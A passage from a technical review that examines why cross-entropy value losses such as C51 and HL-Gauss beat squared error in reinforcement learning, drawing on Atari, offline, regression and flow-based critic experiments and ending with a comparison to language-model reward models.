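Farebrother and colleagues trained four versions of DQN on 60 Atari games for 200 million frames, with five runs per game. One version used mean squared error, and the other three used cross-entropy with two-hot, HL-Gauss or C51 targets. All four used the Adam optimizer. They compared interquartile means, which average the middle half of the scores, so that a few games with very high scores don't dominate the average.

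HL-Gauss did best, followed by C51, squared error, and two-hot. HL-Gauss outscored squared error in about three quarters of the games, and by at least 10% in half of them. It beat C51 without learning anything about the spread of returns. Farebrother and colleagues conclude that the cross-entropy loss was perhaps more important to C51's success than the return distribution.

The two-hot result complicates this conclusion. Like C51, the two-hot agent used cross-entropy and had 51 outputs per action, but it did worse than ordinary DQN with squared error. So neither cross-entropy nor the extra outputs is enough by itself to beat DQN.

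The two-hot result offers some support for learning the return distribution. A two-hot target is what C51 would compute if it replaced the next state's distribution with its mean before the projection. In the example, the next state's outcomes of 0 and 2 would become a single outcome of 1, which moves to 1.9 and then splits between atoms 1 and 2. C51, which kept the full distribution, did better than the two-hot agent with the same outputs, loss and optimizer settings. Rowland and colleagues found something similar in their tabular experiments, where quantile learning generally got worse when it replaced the next state's quantiles with their average.

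HL-Gauss did better still, even though its spread is artificial, which suggests a different explanation. Farebrother and colleagues think two-hot fails because it gives too little probability to neighbouring atoms. If they are right, C51's return distribution may help partly because it smooths the target, whether or not it describes the returns accurately.

The comparison with squared error is less controlled than the one between C51 and two-hot. DQN with squared error used a learning rate of 0.0000625, while C51 and two-hot used 0.00025, four times as much. Different losses often need different learning rates, so the comparison may still be fair, but some of the performance gap could reflect how well the researchers tuned each agent.

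The ranking was similar in *offline* reinforcement learning, where agents learn from a fixed dataset without playing. Farebrother and colleagues trained agents on a tenth of the experience an earlier DQN agent had collected, using 17 games and three runs per game. They added a standard penalty that discourages high value estimates for actions missing from the data. HL-Gauss again did best, and both it and C51 consistently beat squared error. Agents trained with squared error got worse as training went on, while those trained with cross-entropy generally stayed stable. Two-hot was more stable than squared error but did worse than HL-Gauss and C51.

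### Outputs and smoothing

Farebrother and colleagues also tested the effect of the output layer separately from that of the loss. They kept the softmax and the atoms but trained only the mean of the predicted histogram, using squared error. This did not improve on ordinary DQN online and gave no substantial improvement offline.

That result counts against two explanations from earlier sections. Bellemare and colleagues suggested in 2017 that C51's bounded range of returns might help, and Lyle and colleagues attributed part of C51's benefit to the softmax. This variant has both features. The result doesn't test the auxiliary-task explanation, because a network trained only on the mean has no extra predictions to learn.

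On 13 games, Farebrother and colleagues varied the number of bins from 21 to 201 and $\sigma$ from a quarter of a bin width to two bin widths. Many values of $\sigma$ did better than two-hot. Label smoothing, a similar kind of blurring, often helps classifiers by reducing overfitting. But the best $\sigma$, in units of return, seemed not to depend on the number of bins. With returns from −10 to 10, a $\sigma$ of 0.3 spreads the target over about 5 of 51 bins or about 9 of 101. They infer that the network benefits from treating a certain range of returns as similar, beyond any general reduction in overfitting.

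The evidence for this is limited at the extremes because the versions with 21 and 201 bins never used the same amount of smoothing. The smallest $\sigma$ tested with 21 bins was larger than the largest tested with 201.

### Larger networks and other tasks

Language models usually improve as they get larger, while value networks trained with squared error often get worse. Farebrother and colleagues tested whether the loss was responsible. In one experiment, they gave an Atari agent up to eight parallel copies of a layer, called experts. Switching from squared error to HL-Gauss raised the score by about 30%, regardless of the number of experts. HL-Gauss with one expert did better than squared error with any number, so the loss mattered more than the extra capacity in this experiment.

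Network size mattered more when a single agent learned 63 variants of Asteroids. The largest networks did much worse than medium-sized ones when trained with squared error, but slightly better when trained with HL-Gauss.

Farebrother and colleagues also compared HL-Gauss with C51 in large networks. They took an existing agent that used C51 to learn 40 Atari games from stored experience and replaced only its loss with HL-Gauss. With 80 million parameters, the new agent scored about 45% above the best earlier result for that kind of network. HL-Gauss's advantage over C51 therefore isn't limited to small networks, although this experiment had only one run per configuration.

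The same change of loss also helped outside Atari:

- A simulated robot arm learned to pick up 17 kitchen objects from 500,000 recorded attempts. With HL-Gauss, its best performance was 67% higher than with squared error.
- A 125-million-parameter transformer learned the word game Wordle from recorded games. It was about 40% better at guessing the word from a partly played game.

These two experiments didn't include C51, so they say nothing about whether a return distribution would have helped further.

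Changing the loss does not always help. *Is Value Functions Estimation with Classification Plug-and-Play for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Tarasov, 2024) tested the change in several offline algorithms on a wide range of tasks. Some algorithms improved on certain tasks and did about as well as before on others, but other algorithms performed much worse. The loss apparently interacts with the rest of the algorithm, so swapping it may require changes elsewhere.

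In some language-model training, knowing the shape of the return distribution can't explain a gain. *Start Classifying* studies tasks with a binary reward, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If this final reward isn't discounted, the return is always 0 or 1, so its mean determines the whole distribution. A value of 0.7 means a 70% chance of success. A histogram of values can still help, for example by making training easier, but it can't contain more information about the returns than the mean does.

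### Noise and changing targets

If cross-entropy helps because it makes training easier, it should help most when training is hard. Farebrother and colleagues looked at noisy targets and targets that change over time, two difficulties typical of reinforcement learning.

One experiment tested the effect of noise by adding a random number between 0 and $\eta$ to every reward in the offline Atari data, with $\eta$ set to 0.1, 0.3 or 1. As the noise grew, the agent trained with HL-Gauss got worse more slowly than the one trained with squared error. But the added numbers were never negative, so they also raised the returns. With $\eta = 1$, the added reward averages 0.5 per step, which adds up to as much as 50 in a long game with a discount factor of 0.99. The larger targets, as well as the noise, may therefore explain the result.

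In the main Atari experiments, the emulator repeated the agent's previous action instead of the new one 25% of the time, a setting called *sticky actions*. Farebrother and colleagues turned this off, which made the games deterministic, and trained the agents again on all 60 games. According to the paper's text, squared error then did about as well as HL-Gauss, so the advantage of HL-Gauss depended on randomness in the game.

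A figure caption in the same paper gives the opposite result, that HL-Gauss beats squared error *only* when the games are deterministic. The caption must be wrong about the random games, because HL-Gauss clearly won the main comparison, which used sticky actions. The text is therefore more credible.

According to the text, both losses also did better than C51 in the deterministic games. C51's lead in 2017 also came from deterministic games, but against a DQN with an older optimizer. If the text is right, the optimizer may account for most of that lead. The Rainbow experiment is evidence against this, because removing the distribution hurt performance there even with Adam. The distribution may help more in combination with Rainbow's other components than in plain DQN.

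To study changing targets, the researchers turned to a task without any actions or rewards. A network had to predict a number for each image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. The correct number was

$$y = \sin\!\big(10^5 f(x)\big) + b$$

where $f$ is another network with random weights. After every 5,000 training steps, they replaced $f$ with a new random network and raised $b$ by 8, from 0 up to 32. A larger $b$ only shifts all the answers, so it shouldn't make the task harder. But with squared error, the network gradually lost its ability to fit new targets quickly. Researchers call this ability *plasticity*. With HL-Gauss or two-hot targets, the network tended to reach the same error at every stage, and HL-Gauss did better than two-hot.

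This test is harsher than most reinforcement learning because its targets jump suddenly. When $b$ rises by 8, every prediction becomes wrong by roughly 8, although the correct answers within a stage differ by at most 2. Values in Atari usually drift more gradually. The test still shows that a loss can affect plasticity when the targets are a known function with no added noise.

The most informative test held the policy fixed. In ordinary Q-learning, the target uses the next action with the highest estimated value, which can change whenever the estimates change. Offline *SARSA* instead uses the next action recorded in the data, so it estimates the value of the policy that collected the data, and that policy never changes. When Farebrother and colleagues trained Atari agents this way, HL-Gauss lost most of its advantage over squared error.

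SARSA still bootstraps, so its targets also move as the value estimates improve, but this was apparently not enough to give cross-entropy a large advantage. The policy changes in Q-learning seem to matter more, which is close to the chattering that Bellemare and colleagues suspected in 2017.

Another difference between the two methods could explain the result. Q-learning tends to overestimate values, especially offline, where the agent can't try an overvalued action and discover the mistake. SARSA avoids this problem because it doesn't select the highest estimate. Cross-entropy might help Q-learning mainly by limiting these errors, whether or not the policy keeps changing. A bounded range of values is unlikely to be the whole reason, because the softmax variant trained with squared error also had a bounded range and didn't gain from it.

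Farebrother and colleagues also report that cross-entropy led to better internal features, so they do not attribute its benefits only to handling noise and changing targets.

### Bounded gradients

The usual explanation for these results is that cross-entropy limits the size of the gradients, while squared error does not. Palenicek, Vogt and colleagues (2025) prove in *XQC* that the length of the cross-entropy gradient can't exceed $\sqrt{2}$. The worst case is when the network puts all its probability on one atom and the target puts all of it on another. The gradient is then 1 for the first atom, −1 for the second and 0 for the rest.

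Suppose a policy change raises a target from 2 to 9 while the prediction is still 2. The gradient jumps from 0 to 7 under squared error, but can rise only to about 1.4 under cross-entropy. An occasional very large gradient can undo much of what a network has learned about other states, even if the average gradient is moderate.

A bound on the gradient can't be the full explanation, though. The original DQN's Huber loss also bounds the gradient, but with Adam it tended to do worse than squared error in Obando-Ceron and Castro's experiments. Two-hot has the same bound of $\sqrt{2}$ as HL-Gauss and did worse than squared error on Atari. The bound may still help, but the direction of the updates, or which states they affect, must matter too.

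Sun, Jiang and Kong (2022), in *How Does Value Distribution in Distributional Reinforcement Learning Help Optimization?*, analyse the loss in more detail. They treat training as a series of problems in which the target stays fixed, as it does in DQN between updates of the target network. Their model applies a softmax to linear functions of the features. If there are $k$ bins and the feature vector has a length of at most $l$, they prove three properties of the cross-entropy loss:

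- The gradient has a length of at most $kl$.
- The gradient changes by at most $kl^2$ times the change in the weights.
- The loss is convex, so it has no local minima that are worse than the best one.

For squared error, the length of the gradient is the error times the length of the feature vector, so it has no general limit. The comparison is less clear with C51's settings. The bound for cross-entropy with 51 bins is $51l$, while the gradient of the squared error would be at most $20l$, because two values between −10 and 10 can differ by at most 20. A tighter calculation again favours cross-entropy. In this model, the length of its gradient is the length of the feature vector times the length of the difference between the predicted and target probabilities, so it is at most $\sqrt{2}\,l$ for any number of bins.

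Sun and colleagues derive a stability result from the first two properties. If we train twice on $n$ examples, changing one example the second time, the expected loss on any example differs by at most $4kT/n$ between the two runs after $T$ sufficiently small steps. For $k = 51$ bins, 1,000 steps and a million examples, this is about 0.2. A learner that depends so little on any one example performs similarly on its training data and on new data.

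The stability proof works for any target histogram, including an HL-Gauss one, so it explains an advantage of the loss, not of modelling the distribution of returns. It also assumes fixed targets, so it doesn't cover the policy changes that seemed to matter most in the SARSA experiment. Sun and colleagues argue separately that the distribution itself can speed up learning. Learning should be faster than in ordinary reinforcement learning if the agent approximates the true distribution closely, but may not be if the approximation is poor. They measure how close the approximation is by the variance of the gradients.

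### Conditioning and differences between tasks

Gradient descent also depends on how sharply the loss curves in different directions. Suppose the loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(100x^2 + y^2)$. Steps larger than 0.02 times the gradient make $x$ overshoot further each time, but smaller steps reduce $y$ by less than 2% each, so progress is slow. The ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature, here 100, is the *condition number*. When it is lower, a single step size suits all directions better.

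Palenicek and colleagues measured the condition number while agents learned to make a simulated dog trot. They trained 12 versions of the value network, one for each combination of three kinds of normalization, two ways of handling the weights, and two losses, cross-entropy and squared error. Cross-entropy gave much lower condition numbers than squared error, and batch normalization, which rescales a layer's values using the average and spread of the current batch, also gave much lower ones. Versions with lower condition numbers tended to earn higher returns.

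They then built an agent, XQC, from the best combination and tested it on 55 control tasks where the agent receives readings such as joint positions. Replacing cross-entropy with squared error significantly reduced performance, and only the replacement of batch normalization reduced it more. With squared error, the gradients grew roughly tenfold during training, while they stayed nearly constant in XQC.

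This is useful evidence that the loss affects the difficulty of training, but it doesn't separate the effect of the loss from the effect of learning a return distribution. XQC learns a return distribution with 101 atoms, so switching to squared error removed both the cross-entropy loss and the distribution. Palenicek and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the condition number for cross-entropy and show that squared error has no such bound. The proof requires a penalty on large weights, which XQC doesn't use. The measured condition numbers are therefore stronger evidence than the theorem, although the link between condition numbers and returns comes from a single task.

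Cross-entropy also helps when one network learns several tasks. If one task's rewards are ten times as large as another's, its errors are also about ten times as large, and so are its gradients under squared error. The network then learns mainly from the task with the larger rewards. *Bigger, Regularized, Categorical* (Nauman, Cygan and colleagues, 2025) reports this effect in an agent that learned nine tasks with a simulated humanoid robot. Rescaling each task's rewards reduced the imbalance. Combining the rescaling with cross-entropy worked better and gave all tasks similar influence on the network.

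Their agent combined cross-entropy with a much larger, regularized network and a learned description of each task. They tested every combination of these three changes and credited each change with its average contribution over all the orders in which the three could be added. The larger network accounted for about 60% of the improvement, and cross-entropy and the task descriptions accounted for the rest. As in XQC, the cross-entropy version also learned a return distribution.

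### Flow-based critics

A recent type of value network improves on DQN-style training without using cross-entropy. *floq* (Agrawalla, Nauman and colleagues, 2025) borrows *flow matching* from image generation, where a network turns random noise into a picture through many small changes. The floq network turns a random number into a value estimate. Researchers often call this kind of value network a *critic* because another network chooses the actions.

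The network takes a state, an action, a current number $z$ and a time $t$ between 0 and 1, and outputs a velocity $v$. To estimate a value, floq draws a random starting number and repeats the following step $K$ times, usually with $K = 8$:

$$z \leftarrow z + \frac{1}{K}\, v(z, t \mid s, a)$$

The final $z$ is the estimate. For training, floq computes an ordinary bootstrapped target $y$ by averaging several estimates for the next state. It draws a starting number $z_0$ and a random time $t$, and picks the point $(1-t)z_0 + ty$ on the straight line between start and target. It then trains the network with squared error to output the velocity $y - z_0$ at that point.

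Suppose the target is 1.9 and the starting number is −4. The correct velocity is 5.9, and eight steps of about 0.74 reach the target. If errors in the first four steps leave the number at −2.05 instead of −1.05, the network can still correct for them. A path from −6 to 1.9 passes through −2.05 at the halfway point, with velocity 7.9. A well-trained network therefore outputs 7.9 there, and the remaining four steps end at 1.9.

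Agrawalla and colleagues tested floq on 50 offline tasks, including mazes for simulated robots and puzzles for a robot arm. In the main comparison, with the same settings for nearly all tasks, floq succeeded in 56% of attempts on average, compared with 47% for an agent that had the same kind of policy but an ordinary value network. On the five hardest groups of tasks, the rates were 34% and 21%. Choosing settings separately for each group raised floq's rate on the hard tasks to 38%, about 1.8 times that of the ordinary agent. In a smaller comparison, floq also beat IQN, which, unlike floq, learns a return distribution.

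Because floq makes eight passes through the network per estimate, it also uses more computation. But with about the same amount of computation, an average of eight ordinary value networks and deeper networks both did worse than floq on the tasks where the researchers compared them.

A flow can also represent a return distribution, since different starting numbers can lead to different final values. Several other groups have used flows this way and reported strong results. In *What Does Flow Matching Bring To TD Learning?*, Agrawalla, Nauman and Kumar (2026) tested whether modelling the return distribution explains the success of flow-based critics. They kept floq's network and settings but changed the training target. The original version averages the estimates for the next state, while the distributional version uses individual random estimates so that it learns the spread of returns.

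| Task | Success, expected value | Success, distribution | Variance of estimates, expected value | Variance of estimates, distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid maze, large | 52% | 30% | 0.2 | 4.5 |
| Ant maze, giant | 86% | 74% | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Two cubes | 72% | 72% | 1.1 | 6.3 |
| Humanoid maze, medium | 94% | 94% | 0.3 | 2.3 |

The two versions had similar average values, but the distributional version produced a wider range of estimates for the same state and action. It did worse on two tasks and no better on the other two. Unlike the comparisons with C51, this experiment didn't use cross-entropy, so the finding that agents can do without a return distribution doesn't depend on that loss.

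Agrawalla and colleagues give two reasons why flows help. The first is that later steps can correct errors in earlier ones, as in the example. The second is that the network stays more plastic, because the repeated steps can absorb part of a change in the targets, so its internal features need to change less. This again suggests that adapting to changing targets is important, and that cross-entropy is only one way to do it.

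The experiment is less conclusive about whether return distributions can help flow-based critics at all. It covered four tasks and used settings from the version trained on expected values. A single random estimate is also a noisier target than an average of several, so the distributional version was harder to train. The groups that use flows to model returns have their own training methods, which may reduce this noise.

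## Tests of the auxiliary-task explanation

HL-Gauss beat C51 without learning a return distribution, but it has just as many outputs per action, so the comparison doesn't show whether the extra outputs help by improving the network's features. In a DQN-style network, the lower layers turn the screen into a list of features, and the last layer computes every output as a weighted sum of those same features. During training, an error in any output therefore changes the features that all the outputs use.

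According to the auxiliary-task explanation, a network that predicts only the current policy's values learns features that fit those values and little else. When the policy improves, the values change and the old features may no longer fit. Predicting many properties of the return pushes the shared layers towards features that also work for later policies.

Suppose that two states have two features each, all starting at zero, and that a training step moves a state's features by the error times the output's weights. An output with weights (1, 1) has targets of 1 for the first state and −1 for the second, so their features become (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Any weighted sum of these features gives the two states opposite values. If a better policy later makes both states worth 1, the last layer can't represent this until the features change. If the network also trains a second output with weights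 (1, −1) and targets of 1 and 0, the features become (2, 0) and (−1, −1) instead, and a last layer with weights (0.5, −1.5) gives both states a value of 1. The second output helps even though its targets aren't the later values.

### Fewer quantiles per update

In the IQN paper, Dabney and colleagues tested the explanation by varying $N$ and $N'$, the numbers of fractions that IQN draws per update for the prediction and the target. They expected IQN to learn faster with a larger $N$. They thought IQN with $N = 1$ might perform about as well as DQN, because any benefit from auxiliary losses would vanish. They tried 1, 8, 32 and 64 for both numbers on six games.

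Scores over the first 10 million frames rose steadily with $N$, as the auxiliary-task explanation predicts, but the long-run scores did not fit it. With one sampled fraction each for prediction and target, IQN still scored about three times as much as DQN over the last 10 million of 200 million frames. DQN averaged 253% in that period and QR-DQN 1,243%, so this version of IQN achieved about half of QR-DQN's lead over DQN. Eight samples of each kind were enough for most of IQN's long-run benefit.

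The long-run gain therefore doesn't depend on having many loss terms in each update. But the experiment doesn't refute the auxiliary-task explanation, because IQN draws a new fraction at each update. Over thousands of updates with $N = 1$, the network still learns to predict quantiles across the whole distribution. A stricter test would keep the fraction at 0.5 throughout training, so that the network learned only one prediction per action, and compare this network with a DQN that used the same optimizer.

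The early speed-up is also weaker evidence than it seems, because increasing $N'$ had a strong effect on early scores too, and that only adds samples of the target, not predictions. More samples make each update less noisy, which could also explain part of the effect of $N$. The loss also sums over the $N$ fractions instead of averaging, so a larger $N$ produces larger gradients. An optimizer that rescales gradients, such as Adam, largely cancels this.

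### Predicting the values of past policies

In *The Value-Improvement Path*, Dabney, Barreto and colleagues (2020) studied which extra predictions should help. As an agent learns, its policy keeps improving, and each new policy has its own value function. They call this series of value functions the *value-improvement path* and argue that features should fit all of it. Features that fit only the current value function are overfitted, much like a model that fits only its training data.

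They prove a guarantee for an idealized agent that alternates between estimating values and improving its policy. If weighted sums of the features can match every value function on the agent's path with an error of at most $\varepsilon$, then in the long run its policies fall short of the best one by at most

$$\frac{2\gamma\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$ this is 19,800 times $\varepsilon$, so the theorem is a reason to care about the path but doesn't usefully estimate the loss.

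They added four kinds of extra output to Double DQN, a version of DQN that counteracts overestimation. After tuning all the agents on six games, they trained each agent on 57 Atari games for 200 million frames, with three runs per game, and saved the networks every 2 million frames. To test the features, they froze those of one saved network and fitted a new last layer to the values predicted by other networks saved up to 30 million frames earlier or later.

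| Agent | What the extra outputs predict | Correlation between feature error and later score |
|---|---|---|
| Double DQN | Nothing | −0.52 |
| Cumulant values | Best achievable totals of random, invented rewards | 0.37 |
| Cumulant policies | Real returns of policies that pursue invented rewards | −0.29 |
| Past policies | Real returns of the agent's own earlier policies | −0.995 |
| Past mixtures | The current value, learned at different speeds | −0.90 |

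The agents with past policies and past mixtures did best, with mean and median scores roughly double those of Double DQN. The error in fitting later value functions was a good but imperfect predictor of each method's long-run performance.

The last column compares different points in training for the same method. A negative number means features with lower error on later value functions came before higher scores. The relation was very strong for the two best methods, but the two cumulant correlations weren't statistically significant. Dabney, Barreto and colleagues warn that these are only correlations, since a better agent tends to have both better features and better later performance anyway.

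Past mixtures are similar to quantile learning. All the extra outputs share one bootstrapped target, the average of their own predictions for the next state, and differ only in how strongly they respond to errors. Quantile outputs also differ in how strongly they respond, but each weights positive and negative errors differently. For a gamble that pays 0 or 2.2 with equal probability, the past-mixture outputs would all settle near 1.1, while quantile outputs would split between 0 and 2.2. Extra outputs can therefore double an agent's score without describing the spread of returns. This supports the idea that auxiliary tasks help, but suggests that predicting the return distribution is only one of several useful auxiliary tasks.

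The same paper also explains how a distributional agent could predict past values without being designed to. In a deterministic game, a tabular update might mix the old distribution with the new target at a learning rate of 0.1. If the target for some action has been 1 for a long time, then rises to 2 for five updates and to 3 for another five, the learned distribution puts probability 0.35 on 1, 0.24 on 2 and 0.41 on 3. Its four quantiles, at the 12.5%, 37.5%, 62.5% and 87.5% marks, are 1, 2, 3 and 3. The true return is always 3, so the spread comes from the values of earlier policies. Dabney, Barreto and colleagues prove that in this setting, with a small enough learning rate, every quantile equals some past target. QR-DQN updates its quantiles by a different rule, so the result only suggests what its outputs might learn.

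A second argument is that quantiles near the extremes should change little when the policy changes, so the network can reuse what it has learned about them. This is because two policies that both give every action some probability have the same best and worst possible returns. If a quantile moves by at most $\beta$ per unit of $\tau$, the quantiles of two such policies differ by at most $2\beta \min(\tau, 1-\tau)$. With $\beta = 10$, this allows a difference of 10 at the median but only 1 at the 5% mark. The argument is weaker for Atari agents, which rarely move at random. An outcome that requires several random moves in a row has a tiny probability, so the quantiles can change sharply near the ends and $\beta$ can be very large.

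If distributional learning already works partly as a record of past values, adding past mixtures to a distributional agent should help less. The Rainbow agent gained little from them. Its median score stayed about the same, although its mean score rose and its average gap to human performance narrowed. The paper acknowledges that Rainbow has too many other components for this result to be decisive.

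### Random rewards

Lyle and Rowland (2021), in *On The Effect of Auxiliary Tasks on Representation Dynamics*, worked out how extra predictions change the features during training. They started with a table of values and a fixed policy. Let $P$ be the matrix of probabilities of moving from one state to another, and treat training as continuous. The error in the value estimates at time $t$ is then

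$$V_t - V^\pi = e^{-t(I-\gamma P)}\,(V_0 - V^\pi)$$

where $V^\pi$ holds the true values and $I$ is the identity matrix. We can split the error into patterns across states, the eigenvectors of $P$. A pattern with eigenvalue $\lambda$ shrinks at the rate $1-\gamma\lambda$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a pattern with $\lambda = 1$ still has 37% of its size at time 10, but one with $\lambda = 0.5$ has only 0.4%. The slow patterns reflect which states lead to which, so bootstrapping leaves information about the environment in the estimates even if the game never gives a reward. Learning from complete, observed returns doesn't have this effect, because every pattern then shrinks at the same rate.

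The next step was to add learned features. To make the mathematics tractable, they assumed a very large number of outputs with random weights that training doesn't change. If every output predicts the same value function and there are no rewards, the matrix of features $\Phi$ follows

$$\frac{d\Phi}{dt} = -(I-\gamma P)\,\Phi$$

The features usefully line up with the slow patterns, but they also shrink towards zero, so an agent that goes a long time without a reward could lose them. If each output instead predicts the return from its own randomly generated reward (a *random cumulant*), the equation gains a constant random term $Z$, and the features settle at $(I-\gamma P)^{-1}Z$ rather than zero.

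In quantile learning, if an agent has never received a reward in a game, every quantile of the return is zero, so 200 quantile outputs would all have the same target. The theory covers only predictions of expected values, but its result for identical predictions suggests that extra quantiles would not keep the features from collapsing. Even different predictions may add little. When outputs predict the values of several policies, or use several discount factors, the features evolve much as they would with a single averaged task, unless the output weights for different tasks start in separate directions. The features also departed from the theory's prediction when Lyle and Rowland let the output weights change during training, as happens in real agents.

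The researchers tested random cumulants on Montezuma's Revenge, Pong, Ms. Pac-Man, Seaquest and Q\*bert, and on a harder version of Pong that hid the penalty for losing a point. These cumulants are invented rewards, which a separate random network generated from changes in the screen. The researchers compared the agent that used them with Double DQN, QR-DQN and two agents whose extra outputs all predicted the ordinary value. Random cumulants generally did well where rewards were sparse, especially in Montezuma's Revenge, where both DQN and C51 had scored zero in 2017. They also helped in games with frequent rewards, which surprised the researchers, although learning was unstable in Seaquest.

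The agents with auxiliary tasks used Adam with tuned learning rates, while Double DQN kept its default optimizer, which weakens the comparison between them. The comparison between random cumulants and the extra value predictions is fairer, since those agents all used Adam. It is also more relevant to the theory, which predicts that the content of the extra predictions matters when rewards are rare. Three other games with hidden rewards were too hard for any agent, so the only evidence from games whose rewards were deliberately made sparse comes from Pong.

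*The Value-Improvement Path* found a similar split. Predicting the values of invented rewards did worse overall than the other auxiliary tasks, but it did best in some games where exploration is particularly difficult.

### Retraining the last layer

Better scores don't prove that an agent has better features, so Farebrother and colleagues tested the features more directly with a *linear probe*. They froze the features of networks that had trained on Atari for 200 million frames, then trained a new last layer from scratch to play. The new agent could succeed only if the frozen features still held the information it needed throughout learning, from its first poor policies to its final one.

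Features from networks trained with cross-entropy led to better play than features from networks trained with squared error, and those from HL-Gauss were best. HL-Gauss learns from the expected return alone, so a network can acquire better features without learning the return distribution. Lyle and colleagues found in 2019 that C51's advantage appeared when the network learned its own features. That fits the auxiliary-task explanation, but these results show that such an advantage could also come from the cross-entropy loss.

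The probe doesn't show that extra outputs are irrelevant, because HL-Gauss has them too. It also doesn't show that better features caused the better play. An agent that plays well reaches later parts of a game and learns features for them, so better features may partly result from better play. Training all the networks on the same recorded games before probing them would remove this difference in training data.

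### The same loss in supervised regression

Supervised learning offers a cleaner test, because all networks see the same data and the targets don't change. Imani and White ran such tests in *Improving Regression Performance with Distributional Losses* (2018). In one task, a network estimated the position of a CT image in a patient's body from 385 measurements. The results are averages over five runs:

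| Training method | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.156 | 0.191 |
| Squared error on the mean of a softmax histogram | 0.092 | 0.127 |
| Cross-entropy, all probability in one bin | 0.246 | 0.280 |
| Mixture of normal distributions | 0.144 | 0.180 |
| HL-Gauss | 0.053 | 0.090 |

HL-Gauss reduced the error on the training data by about two thirds. This points to easier optimization, because a method that only helped the network generalize would have mostly affected the test error. The one-bin version had the same outputs as HL-Gauss but did worse than squared error, much like two-hot on Atari. A mixture of normal distributions describes the spread of possible answers more flexibly than a fixed-width HL-Gauss target, but it improved only slightly on squared error. Neither extra outputs nor a learned distribution was enough to match HL-Gauss's improvement. The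 softmax helped here, unlike on Atari, but its results varied a lot between runs.

Imani, Luedemann and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Histogram Loss in Regression*, extended the study to four datasets and tested the role of features. When they gave both losses the same fixed random features, HL-Gauss still did better. They also tested the auxiliary-task explanation almost directly, by keeping squared error as the main loss and adding the distribution, or its higher moments, as an auxiliary prediction. This helped little. They conclude that the benefits come from optimization and not from modelling extra information.

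Lyle and colleagues had found the opposite in their control tasks, where C51 learned more slowly than DQN when features were fixed. The two experiments used different tasks and targets, so they aren't directly comparable. Still, they suggest that cross-entropy can help without better features when targets are fixed, and that better features matter more when targets come from bootstrapping. Farebrother and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from the contrast between their probe and the 2018 regression results.

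### Plasticity as a link between the explanations

The better-features and easier-optimization explanations can both be right, because each gradient step changes the features, and the features determine what later steps can achieve. In the earlier example, the two states had features (2, 0) and (−1, −1), which are 135 degrees apart. If all values now rise by 8, the first output, which has weights (1, 1), has an error of 8 in both states. A step of the same kind adds (8, 8) to each state's features, giving (10, 8) and (7, 7). The angle between the feature vectors falls to about 6 degrees, so the network can no longer easily tell the states apart. A loss that limited the size of this step would have protected the features without adding any new information.

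Plasticity, a network's ability to fit new targets, is the common factor. Lyle (2022), in *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics*, called its decline during reinforcement learning *capacity loss*. *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reviews work supporting both explanations for this decline, a reduced capacity to represent information and pass on signals, and optimization problems such as a sharply curved loss. It also cites evidence that squared-error-style regression is especially harmful when the targets are far from zero. The drifting-target test with HL-Gauss fits this pattern, because networks trained with squared error lost plasticity as the targets grew.

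*The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) gives a theory in which changing targets harm learning in two ways, by reducing the features' *rank* and by making gradients too weak. Rank is the number of independent directions in which the features vary. In the first example, one output left both states' features on a single line, with rank 1, and the second output raised the rank to 2. Auxiliary tasks are a natural remedy for lost rank. The paper's own remedy, weighting training samples, addresses weak gradients. Cross-entropy limits large gradients, which doesn't obviously solve the problem of weak ones.

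Low feature rank may also be less harmful because it can be temporary. *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing $|Q|$ Is Not* (2026) reports that, in a control agent that trains many times on each new piece of experience, features can recover from a fall in rank, but value estimates that keep growing are a lasting problem. If this also holds for Atari agents, preventing that growth may matter more than adding predictions to keep the features varied.

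Plasticity alone can't account for the Atari scores, however, because an agent also needs accurate values. Two-hot also preserved plasticity fairly well in the drifting-target test, but it did worse than squared error on Atari.

Auxiliary tasks can also help an agent that already uses cross-entropy. The agent in *Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization* (2025) combines a cross-entropy loss for its values with normalization and an auxiliary task. The auxiliary task made the most difference when each update used fewer samples. If cross-entropy and auxiliary tasks worked only by preserving the same features, adding the auxiliary task should have helped little.

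## Which conditions of the games hold in preference learning

The explanations for the gains in games all depend on how the network was trained. Its targets came from its own estimates, its policy kept changing, and it had to learn its features from the game score alone. A reward model is trained under different conditions. Many developers also train a critic during the reinforcement learning stage to estimate the final score of an unfinished response, and the critic's training conditions are closer to those in games.

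| | Atari value network | Reward model trained on comparisons | Reward model trained on ratings | Critic for a language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the target | Reward plus the network's own later estimate | A person's choice between two responses | A person's rating | Final score, often blended with the critic's own later estimates |
| Does the target for an example change? | Yes | No | No | Yes, as the policy changes |
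| Source of the data | The changing agent | A fixed dataset | A fixed dataset | The changing language model |
| Scale of the output | Differs between games | No natural zero and no limits | Known, such as 1 to 5 | Set by the reward model |
| Features | Learned from scratch | Inherited from a language model | Inherited from a language model | Inherited from a language model |
| Usual loss | Squared error or Huber loss | Cross-entropy | Squared error | Squared error |

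The entries for reward models are slightly simplified. Developers may collect new comparisons as their language model improves, so the dataset can grow between rounds of training, but the new comparisons don't change the labels on the old ones.

The auxiliary-task explanation is weaker for reward models because they inherit features from a language model. That model has already learned to predict the next word or word fragment from tens of thousands of possibilities, over an enormous amount of text, so fifty extra outputs probably add little to its features. An Atari network can also go a long time without reward, which may cause its features to collapse, whereas a reward model learns from every human comparison. The loss could still affect the features, because developers usually adjust the whole network and not only the new output layer.

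### The gradient of the Bradley-Terry loss

A reward model trained on comparisons already has one of the main advantages of cross-entropy, a bounded gradient. Let $\Delta = r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}$ be the difference between the two scores. The Bradley-Terry loss is then

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(\Delta) = \log\left(1 + e^{-\Delta}\right)$$

and its derivative is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \Delta} = -\frac{e^{-\Delta}}{1+e^{-\Delta}} = \sigma(\Delta) - 1$$

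Since $\sigma(\Delta)$ lies between 0 and 1, the gradient lies between −1 and 0. It has the same form as C51's gradient, predicted probability minus target probability, because the target for the choice the person made is 1. The gradient has size 0.73 if the model scores the rejected response higher by 1, and only 0.99995 if the model scores it higher by 10.

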